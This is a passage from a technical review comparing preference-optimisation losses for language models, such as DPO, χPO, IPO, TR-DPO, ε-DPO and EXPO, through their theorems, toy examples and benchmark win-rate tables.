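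The proof starts from the fact that fitting the preference labels makes the implicit reward accurate on pairs of responses from the reference. Any policy also maximises its own implicit reward minus the matching penalty. This holds for DPO with a KL penalty and for χPO with the combined penalty, so the penalty takes effect even though neither loss computes it. For χPO, the chi-squared part of the penalty then offsets the growth of reward error with √C, as in the calculation that gave ε² / (4β). The KL penalty is too small at large C to do the same.

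### Four actions and two reward functions

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example like the one they used against the likelihood term. The reference policy picks a safe action half the time, each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless action otherwise. The safe action has a reward of 0.5. One rare action has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the reward class also contains the assignment with these two rewards swapped. As before, neither rare action appears in the n pairs, and both methods choose the wrong assignment.

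With n = 1,000 and β = 0.0316 (1/√n), χPO gives the bad rare action a probability of 0.8% and the safe action 99.2%. DPO gives the bad rare action almost all the probability at the same β, and at β = 0.072 it still splits the probability about evenly between the two actions.

This version does not quite show that DPO fails at every β. According to the formulas, DPO does best at about β = 1/log n, or 0.145, where it chooses the safe action 94% of the time and loses only 0.03 in average reward. That loss shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as χPO's guarantee.

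The full proof closes this gap by adding a second, equally common prompt, where the safe action's reward is only slightly above zero and the other actions have zero reward. A β large enough to protect DPO on the first prompt then keeps the policy too close to the reference policy on the second. The table gives the resulting loss of average reward compared with always choosing the safe action.

| Preference pairs, n | DPO, best β | χPO, β = 1/√n |
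|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00006 |

No single β makes DPO competitive here, and its disadvantage grows with the amount of data. The rewards are small, though, and DPO fails only if a tie is broken in favour of the wrong assignment. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, also object that the policy changes its probability for actions it has no data about. Gradient-based training would not do this if each action had its own parameter. Language models share parameters across actions, so they could generalise wrongly in this way, but the example does not show how often they do.

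### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the policy class contains the best policy under the true reward and the combined penalty. A large network may come close to meeting this assumption, but there is no way to check. The theorem also concerns the policy that minimises the loss exactly, so it does not describe what happens between the first and fourth epochs, when training may still be approaching the minimum.

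The factor e^(2R) grows quickly, from 7.4 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5, and the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model, in which large reward gaps produce nearly unanimous labels that contain little information about the size of the gap. They also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this form if preferences do not follow from a reward, for example when the preferences form cycles.

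Coverage is a harder problem for language models. C is never smaller than e^KL. A policy whose 200-token summaries drift from the reference by 0.1 nats per token has a KL divergence of 20 and a coverage coefficient of at least 485 million, thousands of times the number of training pairs in TL;DR. The bound then exceeds the largest possible reward, so it is uninformative. The theorem is therefore useful for comparison policies close to the reference, or for suggesting how to design a loss, but it does not predict how χPO behaves at the distances that language models reach.

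The best β depends on C* and the true rewards, which are both unknown, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select β from data. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids having to know C*, but the error then grows with C* rather than √C*. Practitioners still have to try several values of β and measure response quality, as with DPO.

Finally, the theorem assumes that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, but many projects use existing datasets with responses from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can then fail even with only three actions. In their first example, the data cover the best action well but a poor one badly. If the poor action wins a rare comparison by chance, DPO, IPO and χPO all give it too much probability. In their second example, the initial policy is already the best in its class, and training on an unlucky comparison makes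 it worse. Each failure occurs with probability at least about 10%, however large the dataset. For χPO, the first result holds for β up to 1/3 and the second for β up to 1. The policy class in these examples keeps every action's probability fairly close to the reference, so limiting the ratios offers little protection.

### Summaries after one, two and four epochs

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They trained separate runs of one, two and four epochs at two values of β, each with three random seeds. They then used GPT-4o to compare the final models' summaries with the dataset's on 512 prompts, randomising the order of each pair. The table gives win rates and their standard errors over seeds.

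| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO have about the same win rate. Between one and four epochs, DPO's win rate drops by 17.8 points and χPO's by 8.5. The difference between the two drops is about three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence for an experiment with three seeds. At β = 0.005 the advantage of χPO is clear without a statistical test, because DPO collapses while χPO's win rate after one epoch is only about 6 points lower than at β = 0.05.

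The table shows that χPO is much less sensitive than DPO to β and the number of epochs, but it does not show that χPO has a flatter curve of win rate against KL divergence. In a two-epoch run with regular evaluations, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO improved and levelled off. χPO also had a much lower KL divergence at the same β, so it may have done better because it loses less quality at a given divergence or because it stayed closer to the starting model. Huang and colleagues do not plot win rate against KL divergence to distinguish the two explanations. They also omit the starting model's win rate, so readers cannot express the falls as shares of the gain from preference training. χPO does still decline, dropping to 48.0% after four epochs.

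A further difficulty is that these runs did not all use the link in the theorem. Huang and colleagues found that large probability ratios could make training unstable, and used the more general link

z^α + γ log z,

with limits on α log z to prevent numerical errors. They describe a search over α = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1, but list the chosen values of α as 1.25 and 2. These values make sense if the list gives 1 + α, the order of the corresponding divergence. On that reading, only the two-epoch runs at β = 0.05 used z + log z, and the other five settings used the fourth root of the ratio. The listed settings also mention no clip on the difference between implicit rewards, so the runs may have lacked the mechanism that stops the margin on a unanimous pair.

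The fourth root weakens the penalty on large ratios, and a γ of 0.1 weakens the logarithm. At β = 0.005, where all the χPO runs used γ = 0.1, raising the chosen response's log-probability by 21 creates an implicit reward gap of 1. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability would have to go about 2,000 to create the same gap. Under DPO, either change would have to be 200. The loss at this setting therefore favours raising the chosen response's probability far more than lowering the rejected one's, which may explain much of χPO's stability here. A comparison with DPO plus a likelihood term would help test this, but the experiment included only plain DPO.

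The tuning also favoured χPO, since DPO has no α or γ to adjust and the two methods shared a learning rate. Choosing among four links could account for a point or two at β = 0.05 and one epoch. It is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap after four epochs, and it certainly does not explain the gaps of 36 to 51 points at β = 0.005.

### Tests by other groups

Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the theory. *SquareχPO* (2025), for example, adapts χPO to corrupted labels and to differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any single label.

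The most informative independent test is by Rashidinejad and Tian (December 2024), who trained Llama-3-8B models in four setups. The two "base" setups started from a model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and used existing preference data. The two "instruct" setups started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used pairs sampled from that model, as χPO's theorem requires. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with Arena-Hard win rates in brackets.

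| Setup | Initial model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpsteer2, base | 8.0% (2.4%) | 18.5% (10.0%) | 11.1% (5.1%) |
| UltraFeedback, base | 4.8% (2.0%) | 22.5% (13.3%) | 13.2% (8.9%) |
| Helpsteer2, instruct | 33.4% (23.0%) | 40.9% (29.6%) | 42.1% (35.8%) |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 33.4% (23.0%) | 44.2% (38.4%) | 44.3% (34.7%) |

With existing data, χPO achieved less than half of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. With data from the initial model, the two methods were close on AlpacaEval, and each scored higher once on Arena-Hard. This pattern fits the theorem's assumption about where the data come from, but the setups also differ in how much the model had left to learn. The base models started with low scores and needed to change a lot, which a strong penalty on large ratios discourages. Rashidinejad and Tian call this underoptimisation and argue that lowering β does not always fix it, because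 it may help on one prompt and cause overoptimisation on another.

These results are final scores at one setting per method, so they do not contradict χPO's stability in long runs. They do show that its stability can come with a lower score. On the two base setups, χPO finished 7 to 9 points below DPO on AlpacaEval, so keeping the same score through further training would still leave it below DPO's result.

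## Studies that test several losses side by side

Training every loss on the same data at several values of β and plotting quality against KL gives a fairer comparison than the single settings used for χPO and DPO on AlpacaEval. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generalized Preference Optimization* for six losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, and found that all six produced much the same curve. Later studies report larger differences, but most show only one point on each curve.

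### Six losses on one curve

Tang and colleagues treat preference learning as classification, in which the model predicts which of two responses won. Any standard classification loss f then becomes a preference loss f(βh). Near the reference, where h is small, a smooth f is close to

f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

The linear term rewards a larger margin, while the squared term penalises any margin other than zero. Together they amount to IPO's loss with the coefficient β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|, scaled so that IPO's target margin is one over the coefficient. For DPO the ratio is ½, so DPO at β = 0.2 starts out like IPO at 0.1. The table lists this coefficient for all six losses at β = 0.1.

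| Loss | f(z), with z = βh | Equivalent IPO coefficient | Effect on a very large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO (squared) | (z − 1)² | 0.1 | Pulls it back |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 0.1 | None |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | No equivalent | None |
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.05 | Widens it, ever more slowly |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 0.1 | Widens it, ever more slowly |
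| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | 0.05 | Widens it, ever more slowly |

Tang and colleagues call all six losses convex, but the Savage loss can't be convex because it levels off at 1 for badly misranked pairs. This mistake doesn't affect the experiment.

A preference model with 11 billion parameters first relabelled the TL;DR summarisation pairs, and much smaller T5 models were then trained on the new labels. The paper gives the size of these smaller models as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another. Each run lasted 20,000 steps at one of two constant learning rates, with an evaluation every 2,000 steps. At the listed batch size of 32, a run would be about seven passes through the data. For DPO, β ranged from 0.01 to 100. The 11-billion-parameter model also judged each checkpoint by comparing its summaries with those of a strong fixed policy on 256 prompts.

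For every loss, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. The peak win rates were similar and occurred at similar KLs, but at different values of β. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at β near 1, and the others mostly near 10. Tang and colleagues conclude that with any of these losses, some combination of β and training steps can reach a given level of performance.

This is shifting, because the main change is in which β reaches the peak. The result may also explain why IPO's runs in Rafailov and colleagues' study stopped at lower KLs and declined less. At large β, Tang and colleagues found a lower median KL for IPO's squared loss than for DPO, with SLiC in between. At small β, the KLs hardly differed, so IPO's finite target did little to limit drift in the runs that drifted furthest.

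Their explanation resembles Nguyen and colleagues' account of the squared-margin term in DPO. The gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of ½h², half the squared margin, averaged over pairs that the policy generates. A preference loss instead penalises ½h² on the pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues found that KL and the squared margin rose together when β was large, but that the relationship weakened when β was small and the margins grew quickly.

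The expansion does not fully explain the best values of β. It predicts that DPO needs twice IPO's coefficient, but the observed factor was about ten. It also predicts no difference between IPO and the exponential loss. The behaviour at large margins probably matters too. The best β is also uncertain, since a separate plot for DPO suggests a value near 1.

Tang and colleagues did not test conservative DPO, but it belongs to the same family of losses. With ε = 0.1, its equivalent IPO coefficient is 0.625β, against 0.5β for DPO, so at first it should act like DPO with β raised by a quarter. We would expect it to follow the same curve on clean labels. We can't judge its benefit on wrong labels from this experiment, because the same model supplied every label and judged the results.

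The curves are judged similar by eye, from scattered points pooled over β and training time. Tang and colleagues do not fit a formula to each loss or report the number of seeds. The standard error is about 3 points at each checkpoint, so a modest difference in the decline after the peak could go unnoticed. The prompts also came from the training set. Still, the study includes many runs on both sides of the peak, so if IPO had flattened the curve a lot, the effect should have been visible.

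A second experiment used the original human labels. PaLM-2 compared 2,000 summaries from each model with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. All six losses again had similar best win rates, at β between 0.1 and 1, and they performed about equally well when compared directly at β = 0.1. In this experiment, the win rate dropped more sharply when β was too large than when it was too small, so the main risk was keeping the model too close to the reference.

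### ε-DPO and the cost of moving the reference

TR-DPO changes the reference rather than the outer function, so Tang and colleagues' finding of similar results across six losses does not cover it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* compares TR-DPO with DPO and with ε-DPO, which keeps the reference fixed and adjusts β during training. The ε in ε-DPO is a step size, unrelated to label noise.

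For each pair, ε-DPO estimates whether a slightly smaller β would separate the chosen and rejected responses better. Training a new model for each β would be far too expensive, so the method approximates one from logits it has already computed. It adds ε times the difference between the policy's and the reference's logits to imitate a smaller β, and subtracts the same amount to imitate a larger one. The log-probability gap between the two responses then decides the coefficient:

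- if the gap widens as β falls, the pair uses β / (1 + ε);
- if the gap widens as β rises, the pair uses β / (1 − ε);
- otherwise β stays the same.

The batch average becomes β for the next step. With ε = 0.01, β would fall to 37% of its starting value after a hundred steps in which every pair gave a smaller β.

The comparison used Gemma-2-2B, trained for one epoch on helpful and harmless dialogue with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. PairRM, a model that ranks pairs of responses, compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones. Both forms of TR-DPO reached higher KLs than DPO and ε-DPO, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. ε-DPO also had a higher best win rate than DPO. The paper concludes that updating the reference on a fixed schedule increases KL more than the improvement requires.

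TR-DPO's higher KL at a given β is expected, because each reset lets the margin grow again. The comparison at equal KL is more informative, but it is between TR-DPO and ε-DPO. The stated conclusion that TR-DPO did worse therefore does not directly contradict Gorbatovski and colleagues' own plot, where TR-DPO did better than plain DPO at high KL.

The settings may also have put TR-DPO at a disadvantage. It ran with α = 0.6 for soft updates and a reference reset every 128 steps for hard ones, and neither value was tuned. Gorbatovski and colleagues preferred 512 steps on their Pythia models, and their dialogue model lost clearly to DPO when the reference was reset every 64 steps. Testing several reset intervals would show whether the extra KL comes from moving the reference at all or from moving it too often.

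The paper presents its results as a Pareto frontier. Strictly defined, a Pareto frontier includes only the runs that no other run beats on both quality and KL, so it omits everything past the peak. Even with those runs included, four values of β per method would show the decline poorly. The results are evidence about how efficiently each method reaches good performance, but they provide little evidence about flattening.

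Another experiment tracked Llama-3-8B-Instruct over one epoch. Larger values of ε made both KL and the AlpacaEval 2 score rise faster. Part of ε-DPO's advantage after a fixed number of steps may therefore come from moving away from the reference model faster.

### Targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues compared DPO and IPO with a method that gives each pair its own target margin. They train a separate reward model r on the preference data, then fit the policy by minimising

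[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh]².

This loss is IPO's squared error with a target of (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β. It is called distillation because the policy learns to reproduce another model's scores. A finite reward gap gives a finite target even when nothing contradicts the label. One variant uses five reward models, matches whichever is closest to the policy's current implicit rewards, and adds a penalty on forward KL.

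They also tested DPO with only the forward KL penalty, which is the reference-sample version of the likelihood term. If we give the penalty weight β/α, estimate it from the responses in the pair and hold the chosen response's probability fixed, the loss is lowest at a margin of h = (1/β) log(α − 1). Conservative DPO with ε = 1/α has the same cap. At β = 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.01, the margin is 22.

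The main experiment tested the effect of a misleading pattern in the labels. An "oracle" reward model relabelled TL;DR, and the researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Across all relabelled pairs that differed clearly in length, the longer summary won 61% of the time. The researchers trained PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, for 10,000 steps, or about five epochs. They tried seven coefficient values for each loss, from 0.01 to 100 for DPO and from 0.01 to 25 for IPO. They used a validation set to choose which model to report, and the oracle scored that model's summaries.

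When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every distilled version beat both DPO and IPO, with p-values below 0.01. The version with five reward models generally did best in that range, while distillation from a single reward model did best when the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time. DPO with the forward KL penalty showed no benefit over distillation, but the penalty's weight rose only from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, so a stronger penalty might still help.

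The researchers also tuned DPO and IPO, so a badly chosen β probably does not explain distillation's lead. But selecting the best setting compares the methods only at their peak performance and leaves out the runs past that peak. The five-model version's gain also depends partly on its design, because the researchers deliberately gave its reward models different length biases, some of which differed from the training set's.

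With no added bias, the differences were small. On helpfulness dialogues, Gemini 1.0 Ultra preferred the five-model version to the supervised fine-tuned model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons, the five-model version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

IPO and DPO with a forward KL penalty respond differently to redundant comparisons in a small theoretical example. In the bandit experiment with a consistent ranking, IPO with a target margin of 5 put y_a and y_c 6.7 apart. The gap would be 10 without the label "y_a beats y_c", so this label weakens a ranking it should strengthen. In Fisch and colleagues' calculations, DPO with the forward KL penalty gave nearly the same solution with and without the label. IPO's margins can therefore depend on which redundant comparisons the dataset includes.

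### Explicit preference optimisation

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, criticise all losses that compare two functions of the policy-to-reference ratio. This family includes DPO, IPO and the losses that change DPO's link function. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, if the reference is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, a loss of this kind cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. For DPO and IPO, this is because both losses have a slope at h = 0 that pushes the policy away from the reference, however good the reference is.

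Their alternative, EXPO, comes in two forms. One is

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The first part is DPO's loss with β = 1 and no reference model, and the second is the reference-sample likelihood term. The other form is a squared error that moves the policy's preference for y_w towards a weighted average of the label and the reference model's preference.

Hu and colleagues' theorem depends on an unusual definition of the ideal policy as one that reproduces the preference probabilities, so that a response preferred to another 90% of the time is nine times as likely to be generated. In their bandit test, the ideal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. As λ went to zero, DPO and IPO converged to always choosing the first action, while EXPO converged to the ideal. But always choosing the first action would beat a sample from the ideal policy about 59% of the time, counting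 ties as half, so the behaviour that Hu and colleagues treat as a failure would raise a win rate. It also reduces variety, which an overoptimisation curve based on win rates does not measure.

They did not vary the coefficient systematically for every loss on language models. They trained Pythia-2.8B on helpful and harmless dialogue for one epoch, with λ set to 0.1 for DPO and IPO, 0.05 for the first form of EXPO and 0.2 for the second. GPT-4o judged both forms of EXPO better. They also tested the second form on Llama-3-8B and obtained these scores on AlpacaEval 2.

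| Method | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.33% | 4.04% |
| IPO | 11.16% | 13.31% |
| DPO | 14.62% | 16.71% |
| EXPO, squared-error form | 14.64% | 20.32% |

EXPO's advantage over DPO is 3.6 points after adjustment for length and practically zero without it.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study varied. The table lists the main language model comparison in each.

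| Study | Model | Data | Judge | Values of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Small T5 | TL;DR, relabelled | The model that set the labels | Wide sweep for every loss |
| *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* | Gemma-2-2B | Helpful and harmless dialogue | PairRM | Four for every method |
| Fisch and colleagues | PaLM-2-XS | TL;DR, relabelled, with length bias | The model that set the labels | Seven each for DPO and IPO, best reported |
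| Hu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Helpful and harmless dialogue | GPT-4o | One per loss |

Fisch and colleagues' error bars account for variation from sampling prompts but not from repeated training, and the other three studies do not report how many seeds they used for their language models.

A shared coefficient also lets DPO move further than IPO. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a value of 0.1 gave IPO a target margin of 5. At that margin, DPO's gradient still has 76% of its initial strength. IPO's lower score is consistent with both losses following the same curve and IPO stopping too early on it, but IPO could also be the worse loss. The best coefficient also depends on the data. Fisch and colleagues found that, for both DPO and IPO, it fell as the longer summary was preferred in more of the training pairs. A value that suits one loss on one dataset is therefore a poor common setting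 for others.

A method can score higher than others just because it was tuned more. For its AlpacaEval 2 results, the ε-DPO paper searched over four learning rates and three values of ε, but it took the scores for DPO, IPO and TR-DPO from earlier papers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.75 points. If all twelve combinations were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would still average 2.9 points above their true win rate. This equals ε-DPO's length-adjusted lead over TR-DPO with soft updates (46.4% to 43.5%). Using the same questions for every combination would reduce the effect, and the paper doesn't state whether the AlpacaEval score determined the choice of settings.

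That lead reverses without the adjustment for length, with TR-DPO's raw win rates at 46.8% for soft updates and 47.2% for hard ones, against 44.9% for ε-DPO. Many judges score longer answers higher, and DPO tends to lengthen answers as training goes on. This bias can hide part of the decline past the peak, or raise the score of a loss that drifts towards longer text. Tang and colleagues and Fisch and colleagues relabelled the data with the judge, so their labels and evaluation share a standard, but relabelling does not remove a preference for length from that standard.

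Final benchmark scores are the most common evidence and the hardest to interpret. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO had a length-adjusted score of 40.3% and IPO had 35.6%. Hu and colleagues also found that DPO scored higher than IPO on Llama-3-8B. Tang and colleagues' curves show how two losses with nearly equal peaks could still produce such gaps if training stopped at different distances from the reference model.

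### Evidence for each of the five changes

The table combines these studies with those described earlier. A dash means that none of them provides that type of evidence for the change. The theorems depend on the assumptions discussed with each method. Fisch and colleagues varied a length bias in the labels rather than random noise.

| Change | KL sweep | Epoch sweep | Noise sweep | Single benchmark score | Theorem |
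|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Tang and colleagues; Rafailov and colleagues; Gorbatovski and colleagues | Tang and colleagues, from checkpoints in long runs | Im and Li, for ranking accuracy; Fisch and colleagues, for length bias | Xu and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | Unique minimum if the data cover every response |
| Conservative DPO | – | – | –; one test at a 40% flip rate | Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | –; an error bound exists for robust DPO |
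| Likelihood term | – | – | Fisch and colleagues, for length bias | Liu and colleagues; Pang and colleagues | Error bound that requires convexity |
| TR-DPO | Gorbatovski and colleagues; *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* | – | – | Gorbatovski and colleagues | – |
| χPO | – | Huang and colleagues, at one, two and four epochs | – | Rashidinejad and Tian | Error bound that depends on coverage of the comparison policy |
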